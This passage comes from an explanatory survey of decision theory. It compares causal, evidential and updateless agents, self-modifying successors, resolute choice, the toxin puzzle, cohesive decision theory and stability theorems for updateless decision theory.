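Finnveden suspects that this generalizes, so that Son-of-EDT cooperates based on the correlations its parent had at the moment of change, keeps looking for evidence about what those correlations were, and ignores new ones of its own. The result depends heavily on the ban on prediction. If Alice and Bob could each see what the other had deployed, the updateless program would be a much better choice.

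A successor may help agents other than the ones its parent expected to influence. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's and Carol's about Alice's, with each raising the chance of the matching choice by 0.5. There is no evidence in the other direction. If Alice sends money to Bob, this suggests that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends it to Carol, this suggests that Bob will send money to her, which is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. So Alice helps Carol, whose choice is evidence about hers, even though her own choice is evidence only about Bob's. Two evidential agents that have different beliefs about these connections when they modify themselves would therefore build successors that favor different partners, even if both later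 learned the same things.

### Four routes to updateless behavior

Stastny asks what could lead an agent that is not already updateless to act as if it were, and finds four answers. They have different implications for an agent "born into" a problem, one that had no chance to change itself beforehand. They also have different implications for problems that depend on a logical fact. For example, Omega could replace the coin with the question of whether the trillionth digit of π is even, and ask for money from an agent that already knows the answer.

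The successors described so far arise from commitments made in advance. Such commitment gives an agent no reason to pay if it is already in a counterfactual mugging when it is created. An agent that commits before working out the digit can keep using the odds it assigned then, and pay. If it knew the digit from the start, its commitment does not require it to act as if it didn't.

An agent may also care about the world in which the coin landed tails, perhaps because it thinks that world exists. If a dollar there matters w times as much to it as a dollar here, and its choice is reliable evidence of what Omega does there, it should pay when w is above 0.1. An evidential agent can reason this way without modifying itself, even if it was born into the problem, as long as it thinks the other world is likely enough. This reasoning is not open to an orthodox causal agent, because handing over $10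 here causes nothing there. It is also hard to extend to known logical facts, because no possible world has a different trillionth digit of π, and Stastny finds it nonsensical to care about impossible worlds. An agent could perhaps care instead about possible worlds where Omega bet on the opposite answer, but there are none if Omega picks its bets by a fixed rule that gives the same result everywhere.

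Another reason to pay is that the agent might be a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. Suppose Omega runs a simulation only when the coin lands tails, and the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. Paying then gains $100 if the agent is simulated and loses $10 if it is real, so it should pay if it thinks the chance of being simulated is above one in eleven. This argument works for agents born into the problem, including those that use CDT. But it can fail if the simulation is too coarse to match the real agent or has different goals. In Stastny's example, the real agent wants paperclips and the simulation wants staplers, so neither cares about benefiting the other. People also disagree about how to assign probabilities to being one observer rather than another, and some answers, combined with EDT or CDT, lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss.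 It is unclear whether the argument still applies when the coin is replaced by a known logical fact, such as the value of a digit. Omega cannot simulate a world where that fact is different, though it might deceive a simulated agent about the digit.

Finally, an agent might reject the other theories and adopt UDT directly. It would pay even if it was born into the problem, and might pay even if it already knew the digit. But UDT leaves open how to choose a prior and how many logical facts to set aside, and Stastny sees no compelling reason to set aside those an agent knew from the start. Stastny thinks this route appeals mostly because of doubts about how updating agents must reason about their own existence and location. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, published in March 2024, responds that agents should use their beliefs to choose among the actions they actually have. These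 may include committing to a policy, which an agent can do without endorsing each later act on its own merits.

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that reflective consistency forces agents to converge on full updatelessness, because any agent that can become one today that pays in tomorrow's counterfactual mugging should do so. This premise holds for causal and evidential agents alike when Omega's prediction and coin toss are both still to come, but it doesn't establish the conclusion because it doesn't cover a mugging that began yesterday. The essay points out that the gains in counterfactual mugging go to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes in when it is asked to pay. An agent deciding today still regards those selves as possible, but one born into the problem never did. A reply to the commenter adds that full updatelessness may be unworkable for logical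 facts. If Omega's question is whether some large number is prime, it is unclear how many quick primality tests the agent should use before it commits.

### The theories side by side

In the table below, the two successors come from agents that changed themselves at 7am, and every agent faces each problem at 9am. Omega's coin toss and the researcher's message come after 8am, and at 7am the agents know nothing about how either will turn out. Each agent cares only about its own money in the world it is in, and is sure that it is not a simulation.

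| Problem | CDT | Son-of-CDT | EDT | Son-of-EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 6am | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box* | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 8am | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, scan at 6am | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay* | Pay† |
| Counterfactual mugging, scan at 8am | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay | Pay† |
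| Evidential Blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

\* This applies if adopting the policy at 7am is strong enough evidence about the 6am scan.
† This applies if the prior probability of tails is above one in eleven.

By 9am both scans have already happened, so an unmodified CDT agent takes the second box for the extra $1,000 and treats any payment as a pure loss. A son-of-CDT agent chooses differently only when the scan was at 8am, because in that case its policy causes the prediction. An unmodified EDT agent takes one box because doing so is evidence that the opaque box is full. It refuses to pay Omega because it already knows the coin landed heads, and it pays the blackmailer because paying is evidence against the scandal.

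Son-of-EDT and UDT compare whole policies and let the probability of each prediction vary with the policy, so both take one box in Newcomb's problem and pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging. In Evidential Blackmail, Son-of-CDT, Son-of-EDT and UDT all refuse to pay, no matter when the researcher studied their code. Before the message arrives, a scandal is equally likely under a policy of paying and a policy of refusing, and only an agent that pays loses the $100 million the researcher demands.

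The results marked with an asterisk require that adopting the one-boxing policy raise the chance of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points, and that adopting the paying policy raise the chance that Omega predicted payment by more than 10 percentage points. Neither policy would do so if the agent had learned Omega's prediction by 7am. The results also depend on assumptions about caring and simulation. An evidential agent that cares enough about the tails world pays Omega without changing itself, and even an unmodified CDT agent may pay or take one box if it suspects it is a simulation.

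Son-of-CDT, Son-of-EDT and UDT agree in the second, fourth and fifth rows. They differ when Omega bases its prediction on an earlier version of the agent. An originally causal program and an originally evidential one would be hard to tell apart in problems like these if both changed themselves early and then met only predictors who had examined the rewritten code. They could still behave differently toward agents that resemble them without any causal link. Son-of-CDT defects against an identical program that someone far away wrote independently, while Son-of-EDT cooperates if its parent's choice of policy was strong enough evidence about what that program would do. UDT cooperates even if the resemblance arose only after the change, whereas Son-of-EDT would ignore such a resemblance, on Finnveden's account.

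## Can an agent keep its theory and simply hold to its plans?

The agents in the last two sections did better by replacing the way they decide. People usually just make a plan and keep to it, which is less drastic. If a causal or evidential agent could do the same, it might get the benefits of a successor without building one. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rational agent can carry out a plan that no longer looks best.

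### Changing one's mind over time

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked under what conditions a person will still want to follow today's best plan later, if everything turns out as expected. People tend to give less weight to pleasures that are further away. Suppose a pleasure has a weight of 1 now, 0.5 a year away and 0.4 two years away. In 1956, someone has savings that can buy 1 unit of pleasure in 1957 or 1.5 units in 1958. Waiting until 1958 is worth 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and spending in 1957 is worth 0.5, so the person plans to wait. By 1957, waiting is worth 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and spending is worth 1, so the person spends.

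Strotz proved that people will still prefer their original plan at every later review only if the weights shrink by the same factor for each year of delay, so that a pleasure t years away has weight k^t. With any other weights, their later preferences will conflict with their earlier plans. People who don't notice this conflict keep making plans and dropping them. Those who do notice may precommit by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz did this by taking a nine-month salary in twelve monthly payments, even though he lost some interest. People who notice the conflict may also use what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. In the example, this means treating the plan to wait until 1958 as unavailable.

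McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, calls these responses myopic and sophisticated choice. A myopic agent picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and plans around that. McClennen defends an alternative, resolute choice, in which the agent adopts the best plan and later follows it without being forced to. Strotz had rejected this, arguing that it is irrational to obey a plan just because it used to be the best one.

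Resolute choice differs from binding because the agent stays in control when it acts. Ferrero (2010) argues in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* that a decision has rational authority over later conduct but does not take over and physically make the agent act.

Strotz's consumer changes plans because the weights he gives to different dates shift as time passes. A causal agent that plans to take one box in Newcomb's problem values money the same way throughout, but by the time it faces the boxes, it can no longer affect the prediction. In both cases, the agent comes to prefer another available option to its plan.

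### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which an agent is paid for forming a plan, whether or not it carries the plan out. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a vial of toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the money reaches the recipient's bank by ten the next morning, and the recipient is then free not to drink. The contract forbids outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to enforce the drinking, and tricks such as hypnosis.

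The table shows what four kinds of agent do and earn if the illness is as bad as losing $10,000.

| Agent | At midnight | Next afternoon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans to drink, without asking whether it will | Does not drink | $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on the scanner |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that it will not drink, so cannot intend to | Does not drink | Nothing |
| Bound | Has arranged for something to make it drink | Drinks | $990,000 minus the cost of binding, if the contract allowed it |
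| Resolute | Intends to drink | Drinks | $990,000 |

The myopic agent sincerely plans to drink, so it would pass a scanner that checked only its present plans. It would then change its mind and keep the whole million. But Kavka takes an intention to be a disposition to act, and a scanner that predicted what the agent would do in the afternoon would find no such disposition. The agent also can't make such plans sincerely once it has learned that it drops them.

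The bound agent breaks Kavka's contract and gets nothing. A causal program that rewrote itself after receiving the offer might break it too, because rewriting itself resembles hypnosis, which the contract forbids. The resolute agent keeps the contract because it only makes up its mind.

Kavka doubts that a rational person can do this. By the afternoon there is no reason to drink and a good reason not to, and "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action". A rational agent that knows it will have no reason to drink can't intend to, however much the intention would pay. On this view, the last row of the table is open only to agents that are irrational in some way.

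### Why carry out the plan?

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) argues that the reason for forming an intention can also be a reason to act on it. In its example, two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each would do better if they harvested both crops together. The farmer who harvests first is about to retire to Florida and has nothing to gain by returning the favour. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the farmer sincerely promises to help in return. A farmer who always does what is best from the present moment on can't make this promise sincerely, and so harvests alone.

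Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting the actions it makes possible as well as those it leads to. The farmer who keeps promises can make them, and so gets help. The agent that will drink the toxin can intend to drink it, and so gets the million. Gauthier thinks it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, disagrees with this solution.

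The main objection is that the resolute agent drinks in the afternoon even though, judged by the consequences from then on, it ranks drinking below not drinking. Drinking makes it ill and gains it nothing. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, gives a general reason to prioritize the agent's present options. An agent directly controls only its present choice, so it should treat its past and future choices like another person's. In a prisoner's dilemma it would be better if both players cooperated, but neither can bring this about alone. Similarly, an agent can't justify an act by saying that it belongs to a sequence that would have been best.

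Gauthier replies that the objector already accepts most of the argument. Nearly everyone agrees that, if the donor allowed it, the million would be worth a night strapped to a couch, with a time lock set to release the toxin through a tube in the morning. Making up one's mind to drink gets the same million without the night on the couch. The objector can answer that it is rational to become someone who drinks, but that the drinking itself is still irrational. This answer separates the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure an agent should run, and Gauthier finds no formal inconsistency in it. He objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim when another account of rationality would not.

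Both sides of this disagreement think a self-modifying agent should, if it can, become an agent that drinks. The disagreement therefore matters less for predicting what the agent will do than whether it can make this change while keeping its old theory. Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding": having extra options that lock in a course of action, and having the willpower to carry out any plan. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent that follows CDT or EDT at every step, because it would carry out a plan that agrees with its theory anyway, and if it carried out a plan that conflicts with its theory, it would no longer be following that theory.

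A resolute causal agent therefore keeps only part of CDT. It can still rank plans by their causal effects, but it must stop ranking individual acts that way, including the act of changing itself again. Otherwise it would change itself in the morning so that it wouldn't drink.

### When a commitment lapses

A resolute agent also needs to know which plans to keep. Someone who has forgotten an important job interview tomorrow may promise to meet a friend then "come what may", and would be foolish to miss the interview to keep the promise. Gauthier first considers a rule that exempts commitments that were irrational to make, and rejects it. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If buyers felt free to break any offer they later thought excessive, sellers would not trust them, and both sides would lose.

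In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier instead has the agent compare how well it can expect to do by keeping its commitment with how well it would have done had it made none. If keeping the commitment is at least as good, the agent keeps it; otherwise the commitment lapses and the agent does whatever now looks best. The buyer pays the $100, provided the object is worth that much, and the person who forgot about the interview breaks the promise and goes to the interview. In the toxin puzzle, the agent drinks the toxin because keeping the commitment leaves it $990,000 better off than making none.

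The test works less well when a commitment is a gamble. In Gauthier's version of the harvest, helping each other leaves the farmer with 8 if chance is favourable, which has a probability of 0.8, and 0 otherwise. Without help the farmer gets 5. A promise to return the help has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so it is worth making. But if chance is unfavourable, keeping the promise leaves the farmer with 0 instead of 5, so the promise lapses. The neighbour would get 10 from a promise that always held, but one that holds only when chance is favourable is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, less than the 9 from harvesting alone. The neighbour foresees this and refuses to help, so the farmer gets 5.

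An agent that used this test would also fail to pay in a single counterfactual mugging. Suppose that before the coin toss it resolved to pay. If the coin lands heads, keeping the resolution costs $10, while an agent that had never made it would lose nothing. The agent therefore drops the resolution, and Omega would have foreseen this and not paid the prize on tails.

Threats have the same problem, because carrying out a failed threat hurts the person who made it. Gauthier had defended deterrence in earlier work but now concluded that when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was a mistake. An updateless agent would not let that information change its policy. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes what can happen to someone who ignores such information. Two people on a desert island can see each other's dispositions. One regularly tries to enslave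 the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other becomes disposed to ignore threats, since this is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat and die, but later revised this view.

Letting commitments lapse would save the islander's life, but it would also make an agent easier to blackmail. Suppose that before the researcher sees its code, the AI system in the ordinary blackmail case resolves to refuse. If the virus came anyway, refusing would cost the system $150 million, whereas without the resolution it would have paid $100 million. So by Gauthier's test, it should pay. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus.

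An agent that applies the test to single commitments is therefore not a fixed point. The farmer would gain 1.4 by becoming someone whose promises never lapse, and the AI system would gain $100 million by becoming one that refuses no matter what. Gauthier proposes applying the test to policies instead. A firm with a policy of retaliating against price-cutting may lose by retaliating this time and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. This helps an agent that meets many such situations, but not one that faces a single large gamble.

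A strictly resolute agent keeps to the plan it originally ranked best, even after bad luck. Like Son-of-CDT, strict resoluteness is stable because the original ranking already included plans in which the agent later changes itself. The agent doesn't need to edit its code to stay resolute, but it must keep judging changes to itself by that original ranking.

### Do causal agents need resolve?

A causal agent would have less use for resolve if it always later wanted to carry out the plans it ranks highest. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz examines when this holds for agents whose desires don't change and who learn nothing relevant between choices. The answer depends on the version of CDT. A permissive version lets an agent choose any option that has the highest causal expected value given that the agent will choose it. A best-equilibrium version requires the agent to choose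 the most valuable of these options.

Under the permissive version, if a plan is acceptable at the start, the rest of it stays acceptable as the agent carries it out. With some further assumptions, each individual step is acceptable too. Schwarz has no proof for some odd cases in which an agent can't tell what it would do later. Under the best-equilibrium version, both results fail.

Schwarz's counterexample adapts a problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and the transparent box is empty. The agent may take one box or both, or let a coin decide. The predictor foresees the agent's choice infallibly but can't foresee the coin. Before the box is opened, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

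| Plan | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet she was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet she was wrong | $125 | $25 |

If the agent had to choose a whole plan, it could not settle on taking one box and betting that the predictor was right. If it planned to do that, it would expect her to have predicted one box, so taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong would look $50 better. The only plan that still looks best once the agent expects to follow it is to toss the coin and bet that she was wrong. That plan is worth $75 on average, because each prediction is then equally likely.

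An agent that makes the two choices separately knows that it will later bet on the prediction being right. Given that bet, taking one box is worth $125 if the predictor foresaw it, and switching to both boxes would leave only $25. The best-equilibrium agent takes one box and gets $125, which is $50 more than it would earn by planning ahead and keeping to the plan. Schwarz therefore says it should not bind its later choice even if it can. The ability to control both choices at once is a disadvantage here because it makes the box less likely to contain the $100.

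In other cases a causal agent would benefit from holding to a plan. A commenter on Schwarz's post describes an agent that chooses one of three boxes, A, B and C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. If the agent assigns probability x to the predictor having expected it to keep its box, keeping the box is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60. Exchanging is worth $40 more whatever x is, so a causal agent always pays to exchange, and usually ends up with an empty box and $60 less. A resolute agent would keep its first box and lose nothing. Schwarz replies that the case may fall outside the conditions of the results, because the agent may learn how its own indecision was resolved, but still finds it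 worrying.

None of this would lead a causal agent to drink the toxin. Schwarz compares plans as lists of acts, and intending to drink and then not drinking is a better plan than intending to drink and then drinking. Gauthier excludes the first plan because a person who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink, so nobody can choose that plan as a whole. Schwarz and Gauthier disagree about which plans are available, so proving that a causal agent is consistent about its plans doesn't remove its reason to modify itself.

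### Acting on initial credences

McClennen's and Gauthier's agents need to have made a plan. Meacham proposes a rule, cohesive decision theory, that tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the outset, whether or not it ever considered the matter:

- Cohesive decision theory: choose the strategy s with the highest E₀[U | s], and then perform the act that s assigns to the present decision.

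Here E₀ uses the credences (probabilities) and utilities the agent started with. A causal version replaces the conditional probabilities with causal ones. A strategy assigns an act to every combination of credences, utilities and available options the agent might have, so what the agent learns later still affects what it does. The rule requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment.

People have asked Meacham why an agent should use its initial credences when it now has better ones. He answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, and that the rule should be judged by whether its recommendations seem right. Some seem wrong. For example, someone with a drinking problem would like to go to a bar for the company but expects to start drinking there. The rule recommends going because the best strategy is to go and stay sober,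 but this person probably won't stay sober, so a sophisticated agent would stay home.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory, like UDT, ranks whole policies from a fixed starting point, and agents following either theory pay in a counterfactual mugging that begins after they exist. But cohesive decision theory relies on causal or evidential links between a policy and the world, and has no separate principle about fixing an algorithm's output wherever it runs. The causal version treats predictions made before the agent existed as outside the agent's influence, so the agent acts like Son-of-CDT with the cutoff at the start of its existence.

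The rule's stability relates to the question of whether someone who follows a decision theory would choose that theory. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a theory for a whole series of problems is itself a decision, and he called a theory self-recommending if its followers would choose it. In Meacham's version, a theory is self-recommending for a given set of credences and utilities if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks best. This closely matches the weaker definition of a fixed point, which allows ties.

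Meacham excludes agents that expect to forget things, change their values or stray from their theory, since they could want a different rule for those reasons alone. Even for the remaining agents, neither standard theory always recommends itself. EDT fails to in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. CDT fails to in a case by Arntzenius and the philosophers Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. No single piece determines whether she is expelled, so under CDT she takes every one and ends up with −9. By CDT's own ranking of strategies, stopping after 100 pieces would be much better.

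Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's trouble on her inability to bind herself, not on the theory. Meacham objects that an Eve who could bind herself would face a different problem, and that some rules keep her out of trouble even when she can't. Meacham regards cohesive decision theory as suitably self-recommending, with the caveat that this term was defined for theories that use only an agent's current credences and utilities.

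### Agents that never had a chance to plan

Gauthier's method doesn't help an agent that first learns of a problem when it has to act. If no earlier commitment applies to the choice, the agent does what looks best from then on, as an unmodified causal or evidential agent would.

Cohesive decision theory covers some of these cases, since it has the agent do what it would have planned to do. Its recommendations still depend on when the problem began. If a predictor filled the boxes before the agent existed, an agent following the causal version takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while one following the evidential version takes one box and usually gets $1 million. If the agent's initial credences already include what is in the boxes, the evidential version also recommends taking both. Meacham doesn't count this against the theory, because such an agent never expected one-boxing to make it rich.

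Meacham also considers replacing the agent's actual first credences with "ur-priors", the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence. An evidential agent created with knowledge of the boxes could then ignore that knowledge when ranking strategies, and take one box. If its ur-priors gave tails enough weight, it would also pay Omega, even if its makers had built it after the coin landed heads and told it the result.

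## Is there only one stable updateless theory?

Son-of-CDT, Son-of-EDT and agents that follow Meacham's rule all rank whole policies from a fixed standpoint and stick to the one they ranked highest. An updateless agent does this from the start. The best reason to expect capable agents to end up updateless is that causal and evidential agents keep moving toward this behavior as they fix the losses they can see.

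*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives a deterrence example in which Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. If Alice follows causal decision theory, she lets a theft go, because retaliating would only add to her losses, and Bob steals if he foresees this. If she is updateless, she compares the policies of retaliating and letting thefts go. Suppose a theft costs her $100, retaliating costs her another $200, and Bob always steals from people who let it go. Retaliating is then the better policy if the chance that he steals despite the threat is below one third.

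Updating can make evidential agents count the same evidence twice, which gives them a further reason to stop updating. Suppose an agent has a million copies, each with a calculator that gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, at random. All of them start out 50% confident in a mathematical statement and care about the group's total winnings. An agent whose calculator confirms the statement may bet on it, and should accept odds of up to 99 to 1. But an evidential agent that has updated is already 99% confident, and it then reasons that if it bets, so will every copy that saw the same answer, which is 99% of the copies if the statement is true and 1% if it is false. It therefore accepts odds of up to 99 × 99 to 1, as if it were 99.99% confident. An agent that chooses its policy from the prior uses the calculator's answer only once and accepts odds of up to 99 to 1. An evidential agent that foresaw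 this double counting would prefer an updateless successor.

### One response at a time or a whole policy

Wei Dai's first version of UDT, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), chooses only a response to what the agent has just observed. Dai replaced it in 2010 with the version described so far, which chooses the whole policy. Write o for the observation and π* for the policy the agent actually follows, whatever that turns out to be. Both versions use the prior:

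- UDT 1.0: choose the a with the highest E[U | π*(o) = a], and perform it.
- UDT 1.1: choose the π with the highest E[U | π* = π], and then perform π(o).

Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that must press a red or a green button. An experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

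A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies and presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent is uncertain about its choice in the other round. If it assigns probability q to pressing green there, green is worth $10 × q and red is worth $5 × (1 − q), so it presses red if q is below one third. If it expects red in both rounds, it presses red twice and gets $5. This happens because the agent knows which round it is in, so it chooses a separate response for each. If the rounds looked the same, it would choose one response for both and press green.

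UDT 1.0 is unstable here. If the agent could press green in the first round and also rewrite its second response to green, it would be sure of $10. This change would bring it closer to UDT 1.1, which further supports convergence.

### What the stability theorems prove

For years the stability of UDT was a conjecture, and Demski warned in the essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that nobody had proved it. The simplest theorem that Demski and colleagues have since proved is about UDT 1.1 and needs one assumption, which they call Policy Fairness.

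The assumption relies on the idea of an effective policy. A policy π may include self-modification, such as a robot rewiring its own circuits with a soldering iron. The effective policy, eff(π), replaces that act with one that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as pretending to use the iron. The responses that the rewiring would have forced are written directly into eff(π), so it behaves just as π does without any self-modification. Policy Fairness holds if any two policies with the same effective behavior have the same expected utility.

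Under Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). For any self-modifying policy π, the policy eff(π) has the same effective behavior without self-modification, so by Policy Fairness it is exactly as good. Therefore, no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than all policies without self-modification.

The same proof works for any agent that ranks whole policies, as long as the ranking depends only on effective behavior. The agent can have any prior, however bizarre, and any utility function, and it doesn't have to treat its policy as evidence. An agent that ranks policies by their causal effects, as Son-of-CDT does, can also qualify. The theorem therefore shows that a large family of agents is stable, without picking out any one of them. Because it applies only to agents that already choose whole policies, it gives no reason to think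 that a causal or evidential agent will become updateless.

Another reason Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with Theorem 1 is that a UDT 1.1 agent settles everything in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee. Real agents have to work out much of what to do as they go. UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, but a theorem about it has to exclude cases like the two buttons.

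Theorem 2 does this with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each single response in that policy to be at least as good as its own response to the same observation. An agent that expects red in both rounds violates this, because pressing green twice is the better policy but each press of green looks worse on its own. Given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, the effective version of its policy would be just as good overall, so by Policy Coordination the harmless response in that version would be at least as good as the self-modifying one, contradicting the strict preference. Demski and colleagues concede that the result relies too heavily on Policy Coordination, which amounts to supposing that the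 agent already believes its own decisions are good.

Their Theorem 3 replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about how the agent reasons about itself. The agent must know that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but it need not know what it will choose. Its estimate of the value of that choice must not be too low. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem also requires that each self-modification change only one later response.

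A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the requirement about estimates. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, no self-modification looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. Under further conditions on how the agent learns, the average error shrinks toward zero over time. But the average can be small even if some early errors are large, and a single large error could lead the agent to modify itself irreversibly.

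The assumption of Policy Fairness is also disputed. Finnveden argued that an evidential agent would not build an updateless successor if it expected the successor's choices to correlate with those of different agents than its own choices do. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* extends this to agents that are already updateless. When a human programs a young AI to take some action, that choice probably correlates mostly with the choices of other humans and evolved species. When a superintelligence decides on the same action a thousand years later, its choice probably correlates mostly with those of other superintelligences. If so, the expected utility of the same outward behavior can depend on when it was chosen, which violates Policy Fairness.

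A reply to the commenter points out that every stability theorem needs assumptions. It treats the timing of a decision as a detail of how the agent thinks, which a fair environment would ignore. The commenter agrees that this assumption would defeat the counterexample, but would not rely on it in practice. Until someone defends the assumption, even an updateless agent may have a reason to modify itself if it expects its later self to resemble different agents from those it resembles now.

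There is no comparable proof for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it is stable in fair problems, and they support this with a smaller version of the ordinary blackmail case. A letter demands $1,000, refusing it costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer sends it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An FDT agent that receives the letter keeps to FDT and refuses, even though it might seem to gain by following CDT for long enough to pay. It treats that switch as part of the algorithm the blackmailer was predicting, so it concludes that an agent disposed to switch would receive more letters.

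An FDT agent refuses to pay even if the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, since refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay. So to determine what an agent will do, FDT needs these probabilities, as well as an account of what else would be different if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main open question is whether there is a method for working out such dependencies from observation and experiment.

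### Agents with different priors

Two updateless programs can choose differently because their priors differ. Omega is about to offer two such programs, Ada and Ben, counterfactual mugging with a coin that may be biased. Ada's prior gives heads a probability of 0.5, and Ben's gives it 0.96. A policy of paying is worth $45 by Ada's prior and 0.04 × $100 − 0.96 × $10 = −$5.60 by Ben's. When the coin lands heads, Ada pays and Ben refuses, although both know the result.

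One might expect the programs to settle their disagreement by studying the coin. Demski and colleagues consider a variation in which Omega shows the agent some demonstration flips before the toss that counts. Suppose Ada and Ben both start by allowing for every possible bias, and each sees a thousand flips, half of them heads. Both then put the chance of heads at about one half.

What they do next depends on how Omega makes its prediction. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the flips it has actually seen, the best policy is to estimate the bias from those flips and pay if the estimated chance of heads is below the break-even point of 10/11. Ada and Ben both pay in this case.

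But Omega might instead average over all the flips the agent could have seen, and on tails pay the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of handing over the $10. The benefit of paying after a particular run of flips then depends on the chance of tails before any flips, while the cost depends on the chance of heads after them. Each time the run occurs, a policy of paying after it is worth:

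$100 × (prior chance of tails) − $10 × (chance of heads given the run)

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of heads | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Chance of heads after the flips | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Value of paying, if Omega takes the flips into account | about $45 | about $45 |
| Value of paying, if Omega averages over all possible flips | about $45 | about −$1 |

In the last row Ben refuses, even though the two programs would now accept almost the same odds on the next flip. Another million flips, half of them heads, would not change Ben's choice.

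Theorem 1 applies to both programs. Before the flips, Ada's prior implies that becoming Ben would cost it $45 on an ordinary mugging, and Ben's prior implies that becoming Ada would cost it $5.60, so neither has a reason to change.

Causal and evidential agents also start from priors, but if they see enough of the same evidence, they usually come to similar beliefs and act alike. Updateless agents can agree about everything they have seen and still act differently because they started with different priors. Demski, who is sympathetic to UDT, acknowledged in 2026 that needing a prior is a real drawback of the theory. A description of a decision problem normally includes the agent's current beliefs and options, which are enough for CDT or EDT, but UDT also needs a prior. If the prior fits the problem, UDT gives the best policy, but no single updateless procedure is best in every problem.

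A sufficiently odd prior can make an updateless agent behave like an evidential one. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior assigns equal probability to being on Earth and being in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. On Earth, a policy of paying Omega is worth $45. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, the agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth, even when it is certain it is not in Lizard World.

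A commenter objects that for each world that rewards some behavior there may be another that punishes it, so the two cancel out. The reply is that exact cancellation is unlikely. An agent that starts with a broad prior, and whose designers haven't dealt with this problem, will probably often act for the sake of worlds it knows it isn't in. Letting the agent revise its prior later might help, but then the agent would no longer be fully updateless.

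### How much to think before choosing

An agent's probabilities also depend on how long it has thought. In Dai's original proposal, the agent uses its "mathematical intuition" to judge how the world would turn out given each output it might produce. Dai called the proposal's handling of mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder.

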